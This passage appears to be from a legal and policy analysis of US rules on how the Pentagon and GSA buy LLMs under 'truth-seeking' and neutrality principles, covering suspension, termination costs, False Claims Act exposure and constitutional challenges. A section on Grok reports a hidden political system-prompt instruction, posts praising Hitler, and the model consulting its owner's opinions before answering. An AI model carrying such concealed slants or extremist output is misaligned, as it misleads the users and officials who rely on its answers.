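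Suspending one function is often the most sensible first step. The command could switch off summaries of political speeches and let staff keep using the assistant for travel orders. Under Energy's list of remedies, the department has to wait until the contractor misses its deadline. A military contract should allow suspension as soon as the command finds a serious fault, because staff may otherwise rely on false answers for the whole cure period.

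The government spends nothing to give a contractor a poor performance rating, and the rating can hurt the contractor in later competitions, where evaluators read past ratings. But the rating goes to the reseller, so the developer may face no penalty even if the fault lies in its model. A new reseller with no poor ratings can then offer the same product.

GSA can act fastest. Its final clause reads, "The Government retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time", as Will reported. The June draft had allowed suspension only "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", so GSA removed both the reference to a performance problem and the point at which suspension would end. An official could use this power to suspend a model for giving an accurate but unwelcome answer, although a buyer does need to be able to stop a malfunctioning tool at once.

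*‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes two civil liberties advocates who saw a similar risk in other parts of the clause. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation accepted that agencies should check for bias but worried that GSA's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" could become a pretext for refusing to work with vendors whose content officials call ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that the duty to make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity leaves officials some room "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor", though less than earlier drafts did. A military contract could reduce this risk by requiring the contracting officer to give written reasons within a few days of a suspension, which would not delay urgent suspensions.

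### Termination and removal costs

If the reseller refuses to fix the assistant, the contracting officer can end the contract for default, which the government calls termination for cause when it buys commercial products. The officer can also end it for the government's convenience, which requires no proof of fault, but the command then has to pay for work done and for reasonable costs the termination causes. An officer who doubts the evidence of bias may prefer to pay those costs to avoid a legal fight.

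Trump's order requires each agency head to include a contract term under which "decommissioning costs shall be charged to the vendor" if the agency terminates for "noncompliance with the contract" after giving the vendor a reasonable chance to correct it. Read literally, this covers any breach that leads to termination, even one unrelated to truth or neutrality. GSA's March and June drafts limited the charge to noncompliance with the principles.

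Trump didn't define decommissioning costs. They would presumably include exporting the command's files, deleting its data from the vendor's servers and disconnecting the assistant from other software. It is less clear whether they include retraining staff or paying for two products during a changeover. The higher price of a replacement is a separate loss, which a buyer can often recover from a defaulting contractor anyway. A contract should specify which of these costs the vendor will pay.

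The president's order requires a contract term on decommissioning costs, but neither M-26-04 nor Energy's clause mentions them. Energy kept "any other remedy available at law", so it could still try to recover those costs as damages. A Pentagon drafter who relied on either document would probably omit the required term.

Will reported that GSA's final clause capped the charge at 25% of the value of the affected task or delivery order. If the command bought its assistant through one $4 million order, the cap would be $1 million. If removal then cost $300,000, the reseller would owe at most $300,000. If it cost $1.4 million, the command would have to pay $400,000 itself. If the command instead placed four yearly orders of $1 million and ended only the last, the cap would be $250,000. GSA's cap is not known to bind Pentagon contracts, though it could apply if the command ordered through GSA.

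A cap makes the risk easier to price, but $1 million is still a large sum for a reseller. A reseller that keeps 5% of the sale price would earn $200,000 on the whole contract, and the maximum charge would be five times that. It would either want the developer to share the risk or raise its own price. Without a cap, some small firms would probably not bid.

### The False Claims Act

The order creates no right that an outsider can enforce in court, so neither the staff officer nor a rival vendor could use it to make the command act. But the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, allows private whistleblowers to sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered, usually between 15% and 30%. An engineer at the reseller who knew that the company had hidden failed bias tests could bring such a case.

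The plaintiff has to prove that the contractor made or caused a false claim for payment, that it did so knowingly, and that the falsehood was material. An invoice can be false even if the amount is right. For example, the reseller might bill for an assistant as compliant while concealing that it fails the contract's neutrality test. It might also submit a system card that it knows describes a different model.

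"Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not an honest mistake. In a 2023 case involving the grocery chain SuperValu, the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim. A reseller that tested its assistant, read the results in good faith and missed a slant should be safe, but one that avoided testing because it expected bad results might not be. Vague neutrality terms tend to protect contractors, since it is hard to prove that a company knew it was breaching an unclear standard.

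A falsehood is material if it could naturally influence the government's decision to pay. The label Vought told agencies to use is evidence of materiality but doesn't prove it. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called the standard "demanding" and held that the government can't make a requirement material just by calling it a condition of payment. If the government pays in full despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation wasn't material.

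The contracting officer's conduct therefore matters. If the command knew about the refused speeches and paid every invoice for a year, the reseller could cite those payments as evidence that the government didn't care about the refusals. If the officer withheld part of the price or set a deadline for a fix, the government would have better evidence that it did.

The contractor owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of about $14,000 to $29,000 (at 2025 rates) for each false claim. Suppose the reseller hid the fault while sending 12 monthly bills for $100,000 each, and a court found the assistant worth 20% less than the price. The government's loss would be $240,000. The reseller would owe triple that, $720,000, and the minimum penalty for each of the 12 bills would bring the total to about $890,000.

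The Trump administration has already linked the False Claims Act to its campaign against DEI. A January 2025 order requires contractors to agree that their compliance with anti-discrimination law is material to payment under the Act. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a later order accuses some contractors of concealing DEI activities and promises "strong accountability mechanisms". Order 14319 covers what a model writes rather than how companies treat people, and it doesn't mention the Act. But a vendor could reasonably expect the Justice Department to consider similar cases over AI, and proving that a document is false would be much easier than proving that a model is biased.

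### How a contractor can fight a termination

A contractor can challenge a default termination under the Contract Disputes Act. After receiving the contracting officer's final decision, it has 90 days to appeal to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, a tribunal for military contracts, or 12 months to sue in the US Court of Federal Claims. The judges review the evidence afresh instead of deferring to the officer, and the government must prove the default.

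In the assistant's case, the government would need to produce the contract's test, the failed answers, the notice and the retest. The reseller could reply that the prompts were unfair, that the command's instructions caused the failures, or that the officer allowed too little time. It could also argue that 12 failures in 200 pairs prove nothing about slant. That would be a good argument if the contract set no passing score. The government would find it hard to keep any secret prompts confidential at this stage, although a judge can restrict who sees them.

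If the contractor wins, the termination generally becomes one for convenience. The contractor then gets paid for its work and its reasonable termination costs, but doesn't get the profit it expected from the rest of the contract. The government loses its basis for charging decommissioning costs, but the command doesn't have to use the assistant again.

Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reports that the administration has proposed revising the regulations on contract terminations and protests. The 90-day and 12-month deadlines come from statute, so a new regulation can't change them.

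### Has anyone enforced the principles?

Harper mentions no contract that the Pentagon has refused, changed or ended under the principles, and Will mentions none in reporting on GSA's clause. This is weak evidence that no agency has acted. The Pentagon's templates and GSA's mandatory clause both date from October 2026, so there has been little time for a complaint, a cure period and a termination.

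Much of the enforcement would also be hidden from the public. The government records terminations for default in a database that other buyers consult, but there is no public record when a vendor edits its system prompt after a phone call or a company decides not to bid. The policy would be easier to judge if the Pentagon published yearly counts of complaints, notices and corrections, without naming the vendors.

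Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the Pentagon used supply-chain powers against Anthropic and that all federal agencies were ordered to stop using its technology. This is the best-known removal of an AI supplier, and it didn't involve the Unbiased AI Principles. An administration that wants to remove a vendor may therefore have faster ways to do it than enforcing the principles.

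### Grok and even treatment

xAI's Grok is a good test of whether the Pentagon applies the standard evenly, because its best-known failures offended mostly people outside the administration's political base. In May 2025 the chatbot began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts. In July came the posts praising Hitler. xAI apologized and said that an update had made Grok echo extremist posts by users of X, the social network where it runs. Users also found that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before answering contentious questions.

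The May episode resembles what the neutrality principle forbids, because someone wrote a hidden political instruction into the product. Whether the developer "intentionally" encoded it depends on whether an employee acting against company policy counts as the developer. The order's sentence requiring a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool would apply more clearly to the July episode than its sentence about intent. The searches for Musk's opinions arguably breach both principles, because an owner's views are neither good evidence nor neutral.

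About a week before Trump signed the order, Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon had chosen xAI, along with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The award therefore could not have violated the order. But in December 2025, after the principles took effect, the Pentagon announced plans to add Grok to GenAI.mil and promoted access to information from X as an advantage. The Department of War launched the product in August 2026 as "Starshield AI's Grok for Government".

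In August 2025 the consumer group Public Citizen and its allies asked Vought to keep Grok out of government, arguing that the chatbot failed the order's tests. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the defense award in a letter to Hegseth the next month. Musk had helped run the administration's cost-cutting effort until May 2025, which gave critics another reason to suspect favoritism.

Officials presented Grok as one of a range of leading models. In January 2026, Hegseth said Grok would join the Pentagon's networks and promised that the department's AI "will not be woke". That promise concerned one kind of slant and didn't answer the complaint that Grok had shown another.

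Still, the Pentagon's adoption of Grok doesn't by itself prove a double standard. Pictures from Google's Gemini helped prompt the order, yet the Pentagon put Gemini on GenAI.mil before Grok. It seems not to have disqualified either company over its past scandal. Both companies corrected their products, so neither would have met M-26-04's condition that the vendor refuse to act. Grok 4 later did well on Anthropic's paired test, though that test would not have detected its searches for Musk's opinions.

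The case exposes a weakness in the refusal condition. xAI had several embarrassing failures within a few months and fixed each one after the public noticed. A vendor could continue that way indefinitely without refusing a correction. The Energy Department's "repeated or systemic" standard handles this better because it lets the department demand a broader remedy than another quick patch.

The strongest evidence of uneven treatment is still the order's one-sided choice of examples. To show that the Pentagon is also one-sided in practice, critics would need to know whether it asked xAI for the same documents as Google and OpenAI, and whether it gave the three companies' military versions the same tests. The Pentagon has not published that information.

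## Judging whether the requirement would survive a legal challenge

If a company lost its contract while a rival with a more slanted model kept one, the company could argue that the government had violated its freedom of speech. It could also argue that the requirement is too vague, or that the Pentagon should have sought public comment on the templates, which it apparently did not do. As of early December 2026, nobody seemed to have sued over Executive Order 14319 or M-26-04, so no court has ruled on these arguments. The best guides are Supreme Court cases on grants and contracts and recent rulings on Trump's orders against DEI programs.

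### The government's choice of what to buy

The First Amendment strictly limits the government's control over private speech, but the government has much more freedom to decide what it says or pays for. In *Evaluating the "Woke AI" Executive Order* (2025), law professor Alan Rozenshtein thinks the Constitution probably protects an LLM's answers, either as the developer's speech or as speech that users have a right to receive. He still considers the order likely constitutional because its principles are specifications for a product the government is buying.

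That view rests mainly on *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court upheld a rule that barred clinics from using federal family-planning money for abortion counseling. The clinics could still discuss abortion in separate programs they paid for themselves.

The Supreme Court set a limit on this power in 2013. Congress had barred groups that took federal money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad from spending it to promote prostitution, and had also required them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The groups challenged only the policy requirement, and the Court struck it down. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what a program pays for from those that "leverage funding to regulate speech outside the contours of the program itself". The policy requirement was the second kind, because a group can't profess a belief while spending federal money and then contradict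 it "on its own time and dime". Roberts admitted that the line is "hardly clear", since the government could describe almost any condition as part of its program.

The sample term for the headquarters assistant falls on the permitted side because it covers only the assistant and doesn't require the reseller to agree with the government about anything. A term that made the vendor declare that it opposes DEI, or keep all its products neutral, would be much more like the pledge in the HIV/AIDS case. The order's phrase "developed in accordance with" is also risky because it could extend to methods the developer uses for every customer. It is safer for drafters to limit the duty to the model the government receives.

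### One model for every customer

A developer could reply that it can't separate the government's product from everyone else's, because if it has to change its only model to keep federal customers, the public gets the changed model too. Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) noted that the policy could affect the whole industry because the government buys so much. Federal contract spending came to about $834 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to McCarter & English's *Flag On The Field*, though presumably very little of that was spent on LLMs.

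The developer's best precedent is *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), in which the Supreme Court struck down Congress's ban on editorials by public broadcasters that took federal grants. Under the ban, a station that got just 1% of its income from grants could not broadcast an editorial even with private money. A developer with one model could argue that it, too, has no way to keep its private speech separate from its federally funded work.

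The government has a good answer. Congress itself prohibited the broadcasters' privately funded editorials, while Trump left developers free to sell any model to other customers. Developers would have to pay for a second version, but the clinics in *Rust* also had to pay to keep their activities separate.

Rozenshtein adds that a developer could make a second version without training a new model from scratch. The order forbids judgments that developers encode intentionally, and he takes this to mean mostly choices made in fine-tuning, after the model has learned from its main body of text. A company can fine-tune one base model differently for different customers, though he accepts that this isn't trivial. Developers have since done something similar. OpenAI has offered models for national security work, and the Pentagon uses a government edition of Grok. A large developer would now struggle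 to show that separate versions are impossible, though a small company that can't afford a second model would have a better case.

The order's disclosure exception also helps the government's case, because it lets a developer keep a political judgment in its model if users can readily find out about it. Rozenshtein calls this a low bar and notes that Anthropic and xAI already published their system prompts. A contracting officer who leaves the exception out of a contract, as the Energy Department did in its clause, gives up one of the government's best defenses.

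An officer could also create a constitutional problem by considering more than the product being offered. If a developer's military edition passed every test but the officer rejected it because the company's public chatbot leans left, the company would lose federal business over speech outside the contract. This is another reason to test only the version on offer.

### Political motives

In a news story carried by Jewish World Review, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that the order itself is not neutral because it excludes some left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones. He also suspected that officials would call any information about transgender care "woke". The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) similarly argues that the policy would make companies conform to the administration's ideology.

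The government replies that it may prefer one viewpoint in what it pays for, as it did in *Rust*. This position is supported by *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump* (2026), a ruling from the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland and Virginia. In January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to end "equity-related" grants and contracts as far as the law allowed. In a separate order that month, he told them to make contractors and grant recipients certify that they ran no DEI programs that violated anti-discrimination law. A lower court blocked both instructions, but the Fourth Circuit lifted the block in February 2026.

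The judges upheld the two instructions for different reasons, and only the second would help the Pentagon. They allowed the certification, even though it covered programs that received no federal money, because it asked people only to obey existing law. The Pentagon couldn't use that argument because no existing law forbids a slanted chatbot. The judges upheld the instruction on grants because a president may set priorities for federal money and tell officials to fund accordingly. The government had confirmed in court that this instruction did not apply to activities without federal funding. The Pentagon can make the same argument as long as its terms apply only to the models it buys.

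The government may not "aim at the suppression of dangerous ideas" even when it hands out subsidies, a limit the Fourth Circuit repeated from an earlier Supreme Court case. Trump gave challengers some evidence of such an aim when he called DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies in his introduction to the order. Rozenshtein, who supports most of the policy, describes that introduction as "pure culture-war MAGA" but treats it as nonbinding. Vought's version of the neutrality principle, which doesn't mention DEI, is easier to defend. A Pentagon drafter who restores the reference to DEI would gain very little and strengthen Jain's argument.

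In Jain's example, a military doctor asks the assistant about transgender care and it accurately reports the research. The vendor might do better to rely on the contract than on the Constitution, because the truth-seeking term requires that answer. An official who called the answer a breach would have to explain why the contract also forbids it.

The First Amendment gives a company stronger protection against punishment for its own opinions. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a trash hauler said a Kansas county had ended his contract because he criticized its commissioners. In another case decided the same day, a city had dropped a towing company after its owner refused to support the mayor's campaign. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from this kind of retaliation. The government can still win by showing that it would have ended the contract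 anyway, or that its interests as a customer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking.

A developer could bring a retaliation claim if the Pentagon dropped its model for bias soon after the developer's chief executive criticized the president. To support the claim, it would look for a rival that the Pentagon had treated more leniently. Hickok quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios telling senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model are "pretty harsh", and objects that the administration had done nothing about complaints against Grok. Inaction on Grok alone wouldn't prove retaliation. The developer would need a closer comparison, such as a competitor that did worse on the same test under the same contract term and faced no penalty. The government would be safest if it gave every vendor the same test and kept the results.

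The Pentagon will also have a stronger case when it can name a contract term that the company refused or broke. The appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim largely for that reason.

### Does "ideological dogmas" give fair notice?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking away liberty or property under a rule so vague that people can't tell what it forbids or that officials can enforce it however they like. The phrase "ideological dogmas" is vague. A hidden instruction to praise one party would presumably violate the neutrality principle, but a vendor can't tell whether answers that favor free trade or military alliances would count as dogma or as a mainstream view.

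Vought made this harder by removing "such as DEI", the only example in the order's wording. A drafter can avoid the problem by describing what the model must do, as the sample term for the headquarters assistant does.

Vagueness is a weaker legal objection when the government is spending money. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), artists challenged a law that required the arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants. The Supreme Court accepted that such a standard could be too vague for a criminal law. But it held that "the consequences of imprecision are not constitutionally severe" when the government acts as a patron. An artist who misjudges the standard loses a grant but does not risk prison.

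Contracts give companies further protection. A vendor can ask what a term means, propose a definition, raise its price to cover the risk, or decline to bid. A company generally has no property right in a contract it hasn't yet won. If a term has two reasonable meanings, judges often choose the one that favors the party that didn't write it, though a vendor that notices an obvious ambiguity is expected to raise it before bidding. The Pentagon is therefore more likely to lose a contract dispute over a vague neutrality term than a constitutional challenge to it.

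The vendor's best response is that more than a grant is at stake. McCarter & English warn that breaking the principles could expose a contractor to claims under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages. That looks more like punishment than a patron's choice, so the *Finley* reasoning fits less well. The Pentagon also couldn't rely fully on the Fourth Circuit, which found no vagueness problem in the instruction on grants partly because Trump had addressed it to his own officials. His AI order is also addressed to officials, but the resulting contract terms bind companies. However, vaguer terms would also make it harder to prove the knowing falsehood that the False Claims Act requires.

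### Critics and supporters of the standard

In August 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), CDT, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn asked GSA to remove the principles from its draft clause. They called the provision technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse (EPIC, 2026). GSA had used terms such as "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" without explaining how developers should apply or measure them. It also planned to use its own benchmarks to judge compliance, and could end a contract over the results and make the vendor pay for removal. The groups feared that a developer would adjust its model to please whichever administration was in power.

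GSA later removed most of this language, and Tillipman responded with "Hallelujah". The coalition's objections to GSA's draft would also apply to any Pentagon contract that copied the principles without defining them.

Hickok supports the policy's aims but questions its feasibility, arguing that LLMs have no mechanism for determining what is factual and that bias is inherent in their data and design. That is a good reason not to demand perfection, but a vendor can still commit to achieving a given score on a test. Careful drafting does less to address the fear of political misuse, because officials choose the topics, write the prompts and decide which facts count as settled.

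A judge can't strike down a contract term just because it is unwise. These objections would matter more under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give sensible reasons for what they do. An agency would struggle to give such reasons if it ended a contract over an undefined standard and a secret test.

The administration's case starts from the government's duties as a buyer. In its fact sheet, the White House presented the order as protection from AI outputs biased by ideology "at the cost of accuracy". According to Axios, David Sacks told reporters that the contract language would require models to meet "a standard of truthfulness". On this view, taxpayers shouldn't pay for a product whose maker has secretly put its politics into the answers, and officials shouldn't have to rely on such a product.

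Rozenshtein defends a modest version of neutrality. He agrees with the critics that no model can have a "view from nowhere." But he thinks people can tell an open-minded assistant from a dogmatic activist, and that the government may reasonably want an AI that doesn't take firm, unsolicited positions on contested issues, at least without disclosing that it is doing so.

The strongest argument for the policy seems to be the one about concealment. Staff officers can allow for a slant they know about, but not for one that nobody has disclosed. This applies just as much to Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions as to anything Trump listed in his order. It is a good reason to require disclosure and testing, but not to single out DEI.

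### Did the templates need public comment?

The Administrative Procedure Act exempts contracts from its general rule on public comment, but a separate purchasing law, 41 U.S.C. 1707, generally requires agencies to publish procurement policies, regulations, procedures and forms for comment at least 60 days before they take effect. The requirement applies if they concern the spending of appropriated money and have a significant effect outside the agency or a significant cost for contractors. Agencies can waive it when urgent circumstances make it impracticable.

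States are already using this argument against another Trump order, which told agencies in March 2026 to add a contract term prohibiting "racially discriminatory DEI activities". On April 17, the FAR Council, which writes the government's purchasing rules, told agencies to start using the clause a week later. On June 10, 19 states and the District of Columbia sued in *Maryland v. Hegseth*, according to National Law Review's *Federal Contractors Face Uncertainty as Multi-State Coalition Challenges Executive Order 14398* (2026). They argue that the agencies skipped the required public comment period and failed to explain what the clause forbids beyond existing law, according to Arnold & Porter's *State AGs File Suit to Block Agency Actions Implementing DEI Executive Order* (2026). The government estimates that the order could affect up to 640,000 contracts and subcontracts, according to the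 Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Joins Lawsuit Challenging Unlawful Trump Administration Mandates on Federal Contractors* (2026).

Law360's *Feds Seek To Throw Out States' Challenge To DEI Contract EO* reports that the administration has asked the court to dismiss the states' suit against the executive order on DEI in contracts, arguing that the order falls within well-settled law. If the states win, vendors will have a useful precedent for challenging the AI terms.

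The Pentagon could argue that its templates, unlike the FAR Council's clause, are internal advice that imposes nothing new on vendors. Tenaglia gave the Pentagon's components wording they may change, and the duty to include terms on the principles came from Trump and Vought ten months earlier. A challenger could reply that the statute covers policies and forms as well as regulations, so making the wording editable doesn't necessarily exempt the templates. If contracting officers routinely paste in the template unchanged, it will work like a rule for vendors.

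Vendors could also challenge M-26-04, in which Vought mentions no public comment. Agencies must follow it in every LLM solicitation within its scope, so it is harder to describe as optional advice. The government could reply that the cost is small, since developers already publish most of the four minimum documents. That reply is weaker for the terms on materiality and termination. The argument doesn't apply to Trump's order itself because the president is not an agency, which is probably why the states sued over agencies' actions under the March order.

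GSA is in a safer position. It took comments on its clause twice, and according to Will, formal rulemaking continues while contracting officers use the text.

Among the challenges to the whole requirement, the one over public comment seems the most likely to succeed, but it would help the vendor least. The Pentagon could publish the same templates for comment, read the responses and reissue the templates. In the meantime, the order would still require terms on both principles, and officers could negotiate them contract by contract.

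A vendor might also argue that President Trump lacked the power to impose the requirement. Several appeals courts ruled against President Biden's COVID-19 vaccine requirement for contractors' employees because they doubted that procurement law allowed a president to regulate workers' health. Those rulings are a poor precedent here because this requirement concerns the quality of what the government buys, which is closely tied to the purpose of procurement law.

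### Who could sue, and when

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show a real or imminent injury that the government caused and a court could remedy. The AI order creates no enforceable rights, but a company can still argue that it violates the Constitution.

The Fourth Circuit's ruling helps a developer that wants to contest the requirement. The court let the plaintiffs challenge the certification because they faced a "lose-lose-lose choice": change their programs, sign and risk a false certification, or give up federal money. An LLM developer could argue that it must change its model, sign and risk a False Claims Act case, or give up federal sales. A developer with an offer ready for a particular solicitation would be in the best position to sue.

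Other challengers would find it harder to sue. A reseller can lose money, but it didn't build the model, so it has little speech of its own at stake. Members of the public who use the developer's ordinary chatbot would have to show that the company changed it because of a federal contract and would change it back if they won. The Fourth Circuit rejected a challenge to another part of the 2025 orders, which concerned a report about deterring DEI programs, because the feared harm depended on a similar series of guesses. The states in *Maryland v. Hegseth* are suing as federal contractors, but states don't normally sell LLMs.

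A vendor would challenge a single solicitation or termination through the ordinary protest and appeal routes, but a broader challenge to the templates or M-26-04 would probably start in a federal district court. In a 2025 dispute over canceled health research grants, the Supreme Court indicated that district courts can review an agency's guidance but can't order the agency to restore the grants. A vendor that wanted to overturn the policy and recover its losses might therefore need two lawsuits.

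Senator Ed Markey urged AI companies "to fight this unconstitutional executive order" in 2025, according to a repost of *Trump's order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says*. *Trump's order to block woke AI in government*, an Associated Press story carried by FIPA, reported that several leading providers, including Google and Microsoft, initially said nothing in public about the order. Their silence is understandable, because handing over a system card costs much less than suing a major customer, and Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work over a different contract term has shown that a company can lose business in a dispute.

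Recent rulings give companies little encouragement either. On October 14, 2026, a federal judge in Maryland refused to block the March order on contractors' DEI activities, in a case separate from the states' suit. Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule* reports that the judge found the challengers had not shown a likely free-speech violation. That was an early ruling on a different order, which covers how companies behave. The AI principles should be easier to defend because they apply to a product the government is buying.

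### What tailoring changes

Tenaglia's decision to let each component adapt the wording makes it harder to overturn the whole policy at once. A plaintiff who challenges a rule in general, known as a facial challenge, usually has to show that it is unlawful in every application, or in a substantial number of them if speech is at stake. Without a fixed text, a developer can't easily show that most Pentagon contracts will restrict speech unlawfully. The Fourth Circuit agreed to hear the challenges to the 2025 orders partly because agencies had little discretion in applying them. The Pentagon can argue that its components do have discretion over the templates, although compliance is mandatory and every covered contract must contain some version of the principles.

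Tailoring makes it easier to challenge a single contract. The more freedom officers have, the more likely that one of them will write a term that covers a vendor's other products, or demand that a model avoid a list of disfavored ideas. The vendor could then challenge that term as it applies to its own contract, without proving anything about the rest of the Pentagon. The Fourth Circuit pointed plaintiffs toward this kind of case, and Chief Judge Albert Diaz wrote separately that the evidence suggested officials had ended important programs "by keyword".

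A vendor can also use differences between contracts as evidence. If the Army defined neutrality by a published score, while Cyber Command copied the phrase "ideological dogmas" into a contract and later ended the contract under it, the vendor could cite the Army's contract to show that a clearer standard was available. It could also ask why the same model was neutral enough for the Army but not for Cyber Command. Different missions might explain that, and Cyber Command would be in a much stronger position if its contracting officer had recorded the reason before the dispute.
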